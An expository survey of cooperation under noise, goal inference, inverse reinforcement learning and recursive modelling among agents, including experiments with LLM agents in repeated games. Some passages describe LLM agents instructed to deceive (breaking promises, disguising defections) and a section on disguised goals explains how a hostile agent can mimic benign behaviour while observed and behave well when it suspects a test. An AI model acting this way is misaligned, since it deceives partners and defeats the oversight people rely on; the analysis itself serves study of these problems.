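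This tolerance left room for exploitation. A player who defected in the first round and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than one who followed it from the start. Nobody appears to have done this, perhaps because such a small advantage is hard to discover. At the highest ratio, 16% of players missed a much larger gain. They defected in more than 85% of all rounds, so they rarely saw how partners responded to cooperation. The general result seems solid. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, which succeeded in 2016.

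### Language models in noisy games

Language models may bring noise into a repeated game even when the experimenter adds none. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) matched each model's play to the simple rule it most resembled. The models departed from these rules in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano both near the top of the range. Some departures may be deliberate moves in a more complicated strategy, but a partner who expects a simple rule can't tell them from mistakes.

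In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of agents, all running on the small model Gemma-3-12B, play 30 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They added noise that reversed 10% of the agents' moves. In some pairs, the agents could send each other a one-sentence message every round.

In one game without messages, two agents told only to maximise their payoff cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated out of step, much like the tit-for-tat players above. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a comparable game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

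Across all the games, messages raised the chance that such an agent would return to cooperation after mutual defection from 9% to 22%, which is still less than the one third that generous tit-for-tat allows with these payoffs. The messages helped because these agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed other agents to deceive. These agents broke 84% of their promises and sometimes passed off a deliberate defection as an accident. Deception gained them little in the two-player game, because their partners stopped cooperating. It worked much better in a four-player game, where agents either harvested apples or did the cleaning, which brought no direct reward but kept the apples growing. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them. It often promised to clean and then harvested,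 and the others couldn't punish it by cleaning less without losing apples themselves.

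## Inferring another agent's goals from its behaviour

Whether an agent should forgive a defection depends partly on why the other agent defected. The other agent can explain itself, but a deceptive agent's explanations are unreliable. An agent therefore often has to work out the other agent's goals from its actions, which is called goal inference. Even an agent that observes every action correctly and reasons perfectly can get this wrong, because the same action can serve many goals.

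### Bayesian inverse planning

When an agent plans, it starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. An observer has to do the reverse, starting with the actions and looking for a goal that explains them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled this using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take those actions. The observer multiplies the two for every goal it considers, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

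Suppose agent A has to unload a lorry at a loading bay, and agent B closes the bay. B may be hostile, meaning it wants to obstruct A whatever A does. It may have conflicting orders, such as to keep the bay clear for another delivery. Or their goals may not conflict, and B closed the bay by mistake.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of closing the bay | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
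| B is hostile | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 20% |
| B has conflicting orders | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 76% |
| There is no conflict | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 4% |

The closed bay makes hostility four times as probable as before, but conflicting orders remain a much better explanation.

Suppose A never thinks of conflicting orders. Its priors for the other two explanations, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.07 and 0.93. The products are 0.053 and 0.009, so the probability of hostility is 85%. A has the same evidence as before and its arithmetic is correct, but it has given the missing explanation's probability to the two it considered, mostly to hostility because an accident was so unlikely.

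This difference is big enough to change what A does. In the stag hunt, A should cooperate only if it is at least 75% confident that B will. If A expects a hostile B to defect and any other B to cooperate, it is 80% confident that B will cooperate when the chance of hostility is 20%, but only 15% confident when that chance is 85%.

Seeing B close the bay repeatedly does little to help A work out why, because hostile agents and agents with conflicting orders both close it often. If each closure is an independent choice, hostility becomes more likely than conflicting orders only at the sixth closure. If A had never considered conflicting orders, it would be 99.8% sure after the second closure that B was hostile.

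A learns much more by trying a different bay that B's orders are unlikely to cover. Suppose a B with conflicting orders would close this second bay only by mistake, 1% of the time, while a hostile B would still close it 80% of the time. If B closes it, the probability of hostility rises from 20% to 95%, and if B leaves it open, the probability falls to 5%. If A had overlooked the possibility of conflicting orders, it would still put the probability of hostility at 54% after B left the second bay open.

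### Approximate rationality

The loading bay example simply assumes how likely each type of agent is to close the bay. To calculate such probabilities, an observer needs a theory of how goals lead to actions. Baker and colleagues assumed that agents are approximately rational: they usually choose the action that best serves their goal, but not always. The probability of each action is proportional to

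exp(β × value),

where the value is how well the action serves the goal. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the best action.

An observer that assumes a lower β learns less from each action. If B can only close the bay or leave it open, halving the assumed β changes the three chances of closing it from 80%, 60% and 1% to 67%, 55% and 9%. The probability of hostility after one closure is then 14% instead of 20%, and the probability that the closure was a mistake is 27% instead of 4%.

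To find out whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to one goal. When the dot went around the wall, participants thought that goal less likely than when there was no gap. They were evidently considering what the dot would have done if that had been its goal.

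The researchers compared these ratings with several models. A model with a single fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings, and one in which the goal could occasionally change reached 0.97. But a crude rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from the few cases in which the last move was ambiguous. In those cases, participants used the earlier part of the path, which the crude rule ignores. The experiment shows that people can infer goals well when there are three candidates, all marked on the screen, but real situations are rarely so simple.

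### Different goals, same behaviour

Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. The observer uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes every reward function that would make a given way of behaving optimal. There are always many, including one that assigns 0 to everything, so that all behaviour is equally good, and one that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did.

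Ruling out such useless answers still leaves a large family of plausible ones. Take any reward function r and choose any number Φ for each situation. With a discount factor δ, the new reward function

r′(situation, action) = r(situation, action) + δ × (average Φ of the next situation) − Φ(current situation)

produces exactly the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof that, for the usual model of approximately rational agents, behaviour in one environment can never narrow the possibilities further than this, even if the observer has unlimited data.

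*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward functions that fit past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose one delivery agent wants only to reach the dock. A second agent wants the same but also gains 5 for using the north door, which leads into a yard, and loses 5 on leaving the yard. Any agent that uses the door has to leave the yard to reach the dock, so the gain and loss cancel out if we ignore the short delay between them, and the two agents always take the same route. If a builder then moves the door so that it bypasses the yard, the second agent can keep the 5 and will go out of its way to use the door.

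Changing the environment can help an observer tell an agent's possible goals apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, by watching an approximately rational agent in two sufficiently different environments. The agent must have the same goals in both, and the observer must know how actions affect each environment.

An agent's beliefs also complicate the inference, because its actions depend on what it thinks they will achieve. An observer that knows the agent's goal can sometimes work out its beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a serving player who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. But even when the goal is known, past behaviour may not reveal what the agent will do next.

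*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, X and Y. Everyone knows that the system aims for the best average result, and it has correctly learned how well each treatment works. In the data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. For them, X always works and Y works half the time. Now all patients start taking a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure.

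We can't tell from the AI's past choices whether it would choose X or Y, because that depends on what it believes about the other 60% of patients. Nobody has seen how these patients respond to the treatments when their blood pressure is healthy. They might respond differently from the rest, because a hidden trait, such as fitness, may affect both blood pressure and how well the treatments work. X could therefore work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and Y for anywhere from 20% to 80%.

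Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. With these success rates, the observer can be sure that the AI will choose X if more than two-thirds of the patients in the data had healthy blood pressure. Prediction is therefore most reliable in situations that resemble what the observer has already seen, which seriously limits agents that have to make a new plan together.

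### Goals and mistakes

These results assume that the agent is approximately rational. Real agents make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

They describe an agent as a pair: a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them. If B closes every bay that A approaches, all of these pairs fit:

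- B wants the bays closed and is good at getting what it wants.
- B wants the bays open and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- B wants nothing and closes bays by habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't choose between these pairs by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. If the shortest computer program for the first pair has a million characters, a program for the second needs only a few more, to reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. The third pair may be even simpler, since it needs only a description of what B does. A realistic account of a person's goals has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. For example, people will pay more for goods after being reminded of an irrelevant high number, and this effect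 seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

An observer therefore has to assume something about goals or rationality that it can't learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann did not think this made the task hopeless. People constantly judge what others want, and usually agree with each other and with the person concerned. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong says people agree because evolution gave them very similar assumptions. His example is clickbait, which people click on but don't really want to see. Programmers can train software to detect it, but only by relying at each step on their own sense of what readers want.

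People disagree about how strong these assumptions need to be. One reader replied to Armstrong that it may be enough to assume that people's values are simple and that people are fairly good at pursuing them. The inferred values would be wrong in places, but they would be related to what people want and could be improved. Armstrong answered that simplicity favours the conclusion that people want nothing, and that treating all mistakes as random noise gives badly wrong answers.

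*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests the stronger assumption of resource rationality, which is that agents make sensible use of limited time and computing power. Their mistakes should then occur mainly in decisions that require a lot of thought, and an observer should give more weight to decisions made after long deliberation. This assumption counts heavily against the idea that B always does the opposite of what it wants, because finding the worst action takes as much thought as finding the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar proposal and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply to people.

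The problem is less severe for coordination than the theorem implies, because all three descriptions of B predict that it will close the next bay, and in the assurance game A only needs to predict B's behaviour well. Which description is correct matters when A wants to help B, or when B's abilities change. For example, a B that had always wanted the bays open would start opening them if someone repaired it.

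### Too many goals to check

Even an observer with the right assumptions may have too much to calculate. Agents often pursue several goals at once, and 20 possible goals can be combined in more than a million ways. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham, van Rooij and colleagues, 2014) proves that Bayesian inverse planning is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method works in every case. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) adds that approximating the answer doesn't necessarily make the problem easier.

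The 2014 analysis also showed that goal inference is fast if the agent pursues only a few goals at a time and each can take only a few forms. For example, five goals with three possible forms each give only 243 combinations. Limiting the number of actions the observer sees isn't known to help, because the observer may still have to check every combination after seeing a single action.

These conditions depend partly on the observed agent. Zeppi and Blokpoel point out that an agent can help others understand it quickly by pursuing fewer goals at once. Habits, rituals and shared norms may have the same effect, though Zeppi and Blokpoel found no established social mechanism that limits how many forms each goal can take.

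People also seem to infer goals without checking every possibility. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word. The model that best matched their guesses picked a few candidate words based on the visible letters, then compared only those using inverse planning. It was about as accurate as a model that compared hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. But misleading letters led both the participants and the model to the wrong candidates.

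This shortcut makes A's mistake at the loading bay more likely. When someone closes a bay, A can easily think of a hostile agent but may not think of an instruction from B's manager, which it has never seen. Bayes' rule can't correct the omission later, because an explanation with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever A observes next. An observer can protect itself by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". A would have had to guess the numbers, but giving this a prior of 0.25 and a 60% chance of leading to a closed bay would have produced the right figure of 20% for hostility, even if A never thought of conflicting orders.

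### When the other agent is also responding to someone

Most of this research concerns an agent acting alone. When several agents respond to each other, what each one does also depends on what it expects the others to do. Two hunters who both chase hares may prefer hares, or each may prefer to hunt a stag but doubt that the other will help. An observer who only sees them chasing hares can't tell which.

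*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines this problem for games with several equilibria. An observer who sees only one equilibrium can't tell what the others would have been, and finding even one is intractable in general. The paper addresses this by adding a reward for randomness to each agent's goals, which can leave the game with a single equilibrium. This simplifies the observer's task, but only if real agents behave somewhat as if they had that reward. If the two hunters are stuck in the worse of two equilibria, an observer whose model allows only one may misread what they want.

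Researchers who study AI agents face the same ambiguity. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* often found that several simple rules fitted a language model's ten moves equally well. For example, if the partner always cooperates, an agent that always cooperates makes the same ten moves as one that plays tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. An observer therefore learns little from a long run of mutual cooperation about how an agent will react to the first accidental defection.

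The experiment also shows that an observer could easily misjudge an AI agent's instructions from its behaviour. The researchers told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and did not tell its partner which. They also multiplied all the payoffs by a constant, which gives a rational agent no reason to change its behaviour. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told they were cooperative. For these two models, an observer who took more cooperation as a sign of cooperative instructions would have been wrong when the payoffs were small and right when they were larger.

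Unclear instructions may explain part of this. The game described the payoffs as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions told the agents to maximise a reward. Even so, an agent that wants to infer a language model's goals from its actions can't simply assume how the model would act under each goal. It would do better to measure this for that model in that setting.

### Disguised goals

In the model of Baker and colleagues, an agent's actions depend only on its goal and its surroundings, not on what an observer will conclude. But someone who wants to hide a goal will choose actions that fit a more innocent one.

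Suppose a hostile B knows that A is watching and closes the bay exactly as often as an agent with conflicting orders would, 60% of the time instead of 80%. Each closure is then equally likely whether B is hostile or has conflicting orders. The probability that B is hostile is 16% after the first closure and never rises above 17%, however many more A sees. To keep up this disguise, B has to leave the bay open more often than it would like.

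A hostile B can also behave perfectly until it has an opportunity that matters. If a hostile B did not disguise itself, ten deliveries without a closure would practically rule out hostility, because it would leave the bay open every time with probability 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If a hostile B instead imitates an agent that has no conflict with A, the same ten deliveries raise the probability of hostility from 5% to 6.7%, because they make conflicting orders very unlikely and so raise the probability of both remaining explanations.

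Bellot and colleagues' condition also applies to disguise, which they did not study, if we treat being unobserved as a change in the agent's environment. Under this condition, the observer can't rule out any decision in a situation that never occurs in the data. Watching an agent for longer therefore can't show what it will do when it thinks nobody is watching, unless the observer assumes that it will behave as it does when watched.

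Some actions can still distinguish a cooperative B from one with a hidden goal, because the latter would have to give up too much to imitate them. If a hostile B would gain a great deal from closing the bay on a particular day, and B believes that A won't find out, leaving the bay open that day is much better evidence of goodwill than a hundred ordinary deliveries. But A rarely sees such a choice, and a hostile B that suspects a test will behave well anyway.

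## Predicting an agent that is predicting you

An agent that disguises its goal predicts what its observer will conclude and acts on that prediction. An observer that realises this has to allow for the prediction, and the agent can then allow for the observer's adjustment. Agents that want to cooperate face the same regress. Whether A should hunt the stag depends on whether B will, and that depends on what B expects A to do.

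If agent A can read agent B's code, it might try to predict B by simulating it. But if B decides by simulating A, then A's simulation has to contain a simulation of A, which has to contain another simulation of B, and so on, so neither agent ever reaches a decision. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by asking what the opponent would expect him to think.

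### Models inside models

An agent can stop the regress at a fixed depth, but even a shallow regress takes a lot of computation. If A considers m models of B, each containing m models of A, and so on for d levels, there are m^d combinations. With ten models per level, three levels give 1,000 combinations and six give a million.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) turns this into a general planning method, the interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent in a world it can't fully observe. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. In an interactive POMDP, each state also includes a model of the other agent. The model may describe a simple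 habit, such as choosing every action equally often, or give a full account of what the other agent wants and believes, including its beliefs about the first agent.

Their example is a game with two doors. Opening one has a payoff of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, has a payoff of −100. An agent can also listen for a growl, which has a payoff of −1, and it hears the correct side 85% of the time. On its last move, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. An agent playing alone is 97% sure after two growls from the same side. But if agent A is playing with agent B, and B opened a door between the two growls, the game has since placed the tiger at random, so the first growl gives A no information about where it is now. A is then only 85% sure, and opening a door has an expected payoff of −6.5. A may hear B's door creak, but creaks are unreliable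 too, so A also has to consider whether B was confident enough to open a door, which depends on what B had heard.

To make the calculation finite, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give each agent a level. A level-0 agent treats the other agent's actions as random noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents at levels 0 and 1, and so on. With at most M models per level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. Solving POMDPs is NP-hard if the number of steps is fixed, and no algorithm can solve all of them if it isn't.

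*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed to update beliefs by having the agent track a random sample of the other's possible beliefs at each level. But the agent still has to choose among a huge number of plans. In the tiger game, it can hear six combinations of growl and creak at each step, so a ten-step plan may have to cover about 60 million sequences.

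### Learning to predict each other

Agents that meet repeatedly may learn to predict each other without modelling each other's reasoning. Suppose A and B each start with a prior over the other's possible strategies, update it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always play a best reply to their current beliefs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each agent's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, a condition they called a grain of truth, then both agents' predictions become accurate and their play comes as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium.

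The grain can be tiny. If B's strategy is deterministic and A's prior gives it a probability of one in a million, then the probability A assigns to the whole sequence of B's moves can never fall below one in a million. Each round in which A gives B's actual move a probability of 50% or less at least halves that number, so there can be fewer than 20 such rounds, however long the game lasts.

Kalai and Lehrer's own example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent believes that the other follows the trigger strategy but may also plan to start defecting in a particular round, possibly the first. A best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also one of them, so if agents give all of them some weight, their beliefs contain a grain of truth.

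Accurate predictions don't guarantee a good result, though. Suppose each agent is almost certain that the other will defect from the start, and gives only a 1% chance that the other will play the trigger strategy with no planned defection. At a discount factor of 0.9, that chance would have to be about 6% for cooperation to be worthwhile, so both defect immediately. Their predictions are correct and they are in an equilibrium, but both would do better in the cooperative equilibrium.

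### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

The example works because the agents consider only a narrow family of strategies. They can't consider every strategy, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding strategies as the need arises doesn't work either. Suppose B's best reply to its beliefs is missing from A's list. If A adds it, A's beliefs change, and so may A's best reply. If the new reply is missing from B's list, B has to add it, which may change B's best reply again. The lists therefore have to contain, from the start, the best replies of agents that use those same lists.

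In 1997 Nachbar proved that for many repeated games, no set of strategies can meet four reasonable conditions at once:

- Each agent learns to predict the other, whichever strategy in the set the other uses.
- Simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as swapping two actions, give another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one that uses only actions the random one takes with at least some minimum probability.
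- Each agent has a nearly best reply in the set.

Suppose A and B each choose one of two radio channels every round, and both want to be on the same one. If A's strategy is deterministic and belongs to the set, the set also contains its mirror image, which always chooses the channel that A doesn't. If A had learned to predict the mirror image, A would choose the same channel as it every time, but A never does. So A's strategy can't belong to the set.

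This shows that learning can fail even when the agents want exactly the same thing. Nachbar's theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, where defecting secures the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself without predicting the other's move.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001 by studying matching pennies, a game of pure conflict whose only equilibrium is for both agents to randomise. An agent that maximises its expected payoff has a reason to randomise only if it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. Foster and Young added a tiny random amount to each payoff, which makes an exact tie infinitely unlikely, so the agents play deterministically. If each could predict the other, the one about to lose would switch its choice, so they never learn to predict each other and never reach equilibrium.

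### Reflective oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members. The agents are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is this program more than 50% likely to choose heads?", even when that program can consult the same oracle.

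A program could ask the oracle whether it will choose heads with probability above 50%, then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly the one in the question, and it must answer correctly otherwise. If it answers yes half the time, the program chooses heads exactly half the time, so either answer is acceptable. An agent can therefore estimate the probability that another agent will take an action by asking whether it is above 50%, then above 25% or 75%, and so on. Ten questions narrow it to a range of about 0.1 percentage points.

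The resulting set contains every strategy that an ordinary program can follow, together with the best replies of agents whose priors cover the set. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the set violates its third condition. In round t, one strategy in the set asks the oracle about program number t on a list of all programs and does the opposite. No deterministic program can imitate this strategy, because in the round matching its own number it would have to do the opposite of what it does. Foster and Young's argument fails here because their perturbations can be any real number, while these games and strategies come from a countable list. The oracle can also adjust its answers so that heads and tails are exactly equally good.

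In 2025, Leike and Taylor worked with Wyeth and Marcus Hutter to complete the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. They also covered agents that don't know what game they are playing. Such agents have to explore, so they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their beliefs, and act for a while as if it were true.

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but it can't compute how close its current guesses are. The agents also need to share an oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

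This is a serious weakness for coordination, because the oracle determines in advance which equilibrium the agents expect. In the radio game, one oracle may predict that both agents will choose channel 1, and another that both will choose channel 2. Each prediction comes true if both agents rely on it. If A consults one oracle and B the other, they end up on different channels.

### Agents that stop early

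People seem to stop the regress after a few steps. Experimenters measure how many steps people take with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone is rational and this is common knowledge, everyone picks 0.

In level-k models, a level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks 33.3. A level-2 player picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, players instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and picks 27.8.

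In Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment, guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 24.5. Level 2 comes closest, missing by about 2, while level 3 misses by almost 10. A perfect reasoner who assumes everyone else also reasons perfectly picks 0 and does worst of all four.

Misjudging depth can also keep agents with the same goal apart. Suppose A's radio is on channel 1 and B's is on channel 2, and each can stay or switch once, without seeing what the other does. A level-0 agent stays. A level-1 agent expects the other to stay, so it switches. A level-2 agent expects the other to switch, so it stays, and so on:

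| | B at level 0 (stays) | B at level 1 (switches) | B at level 2 (stays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at level 0 (stays) | miss | meet | miss |
| A at level 1 (switches) | meet | miss | meet |
| A at level 2 (stays) | miss | meet | miss |

Two agents that reason at the same level always mispredict each other, because each assumes that the other reasons one step less. Thinking harder doesn't help if both do it. But in the electronic mail game, shallow reasoning can make coordination possible.

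### Language models as fixed level-k players

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested how deeply language models reason about others. Teo ran six versions of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight family, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of model size, randomness, numerical precision, training and wording.

In the two-thirds game, larger models picked lower numbers, as deeper reasoners would, but only across four of the six sizes. Four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. The 3-billion-parameter model picked about 0.9 when its weights were stored with four-bit precision and about 44.5 with eight-bit precision, so the precision determined whether it looked like a near-perfect reasoner or a very shallow one. The largest model almost always picked 44.4. That is between level 0 and level 1 if reasoning starts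 at 50, but two steps deep if it starts at 100, since two-thirds of two-thirds of 100 is 44.4.

The other game gives clearer evidence. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 and earns the other three 1.2 between them. Teo measured how much more a model gave for each extra token that it was told the others would give, and how its contributions changed as the game went on:

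| Player | Extra tokens given per extra token from others | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.12 to 0.23 | +0.13 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.25 to 0.34 | +0.13 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.47 to 0.70 | +0.15 |
| People in earlier experiments | 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.91 |

The largest model responded to others about as strongly as people do, but its contributions rose over the game instead of declining as people's do. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of reasoning that fits the type of game and then stick to it. The rising contributions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each group consisted of copies of one model with the same settings and may have had no free riders. People's contributions fall partly because they react to free riders.

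A test with a known ending avoids that problem. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it had a fixed length, as the theory of repeated games suggests. But when Teo told the model that the current round was the last, it gave its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings, so it had evidently not worked backwards from the end.

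In a benchmark of 25 models that Teo cites, more capable models do defect in the last round. Another study found that leading models guess about 18 in the two-thirds game, where people guess about 37. The winning guess among people would therefore be about 25, so 18 is more than 6 too low. Greater capability can make an agent worse at predicting people if it assumes that they reason as deeply as it does. It can also remove cooperation that survived only because nobody was thinking about the last round.

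### Agents that include themselves in what they predict

So far, each agent has treated the other's behaviour as independent of its own choice, which is questionable if both are copies of the same program. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents, which do not assume this independence. Such an agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its own actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

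Suppose A believes there is a probability p that B will make the same choice as A. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, A expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. If B is an exact copy of A, p is 1, so both cooperate.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of A's choice. A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A gains by defecting whatever B does. Evidential decision theory, which the embedded agents follow, recommends the action that A would be happiest to learn it had taken. Its defenders point out that copies who reason this way get 3 each, while copies who follow the causal argument get 1 each.

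Similarity also helps with the radio problem, where there is no temptation to defect. Two copies can foresee that if they choose between staying and switching, they will make the same choice and miss each other. They can do better with a rule that refers to something they share, such as going to the lower-numbered channel.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents who prefer simple explanations will expect some similarity between agents. If describing one agent's program takes 20 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 40, but describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 20. Under a prior that halves a universe's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, the two copies are about a million times more likely than any particular unrelated pair. The agents start with this expectation and revise it as they observe each other.

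Embedded agents whose priors contain a grain of truth converge to behaviour that is nearly optimal according to their own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents never take. A might cooperate forever because it thinks that B would mirror a defection, and never find out whether this is true. Supplying the grain of truth again requires an idealised predictor, either a reflective oracle or a similar device that the paper introduces. Even with a grain of truth, agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead may fail to reach a best reply, although the proof relies on a specially chosen prior. Agents avoid this failure if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time.

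The paper suggests that language models are a practical counterpart, because they learn to predict actions and observations together and answer without simulating an endless regress. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models act on their similarity to another player. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100%. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

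Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. In some of their written reasoning, they treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as in the calculation above. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, sometimes reasoning that it couldn't control the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

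With only ten trials per setting, the exact rates are uncertain. A bigger concern is that several models took little account of whether the score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict the other agent's action. A partner could exploit models that ignore this just by claiming to resemble them.

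## How doubt about intentions leads to pre-emptive action

An agent that misjudges its partner in the stag hunt ends up with a hare or nothing. If the partner could destroy the agent, a misjudgment is far worse, and even an agent that only wants peace may attack to be safe. This is pre-emption, which means harming or disabling another agent first for fear that it will do the same.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

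A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both want the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational agents could reason their way from a small initial risk to a shooting.

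At first he found they couldn't. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), peace is worth 1 to each agent, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each agent also has a known probability of attacking without good reason, for example out of madness or by mistake. If B's probability is 20%, A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from waiting and 0.4 from attacking, so A waits. If the same is true for B, neither has any further reason to worry, so the risk doesn't grow. But if B's probability is above 50%, A attacks in self-defence, and B foresees this and attacks too.

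Schelling found a gradual spiral only when he changed how the agents decide. As fear grows, nervous people become more likely to shoot, and a committee whose members have different breaking points becomes more likely to vote for an attack. A rational agent with an imperfect warning system can also spiral, because making the alarm more sensitive to real attacks causes more false alarms. Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of attacking, and false alarms add half a percentage point for every percentage point in the other's chance of attacking. Both sides end up with a 4% chance of attacking. If false alarms add 0.9 points instead, both end up at 20%.

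### The security dilemma

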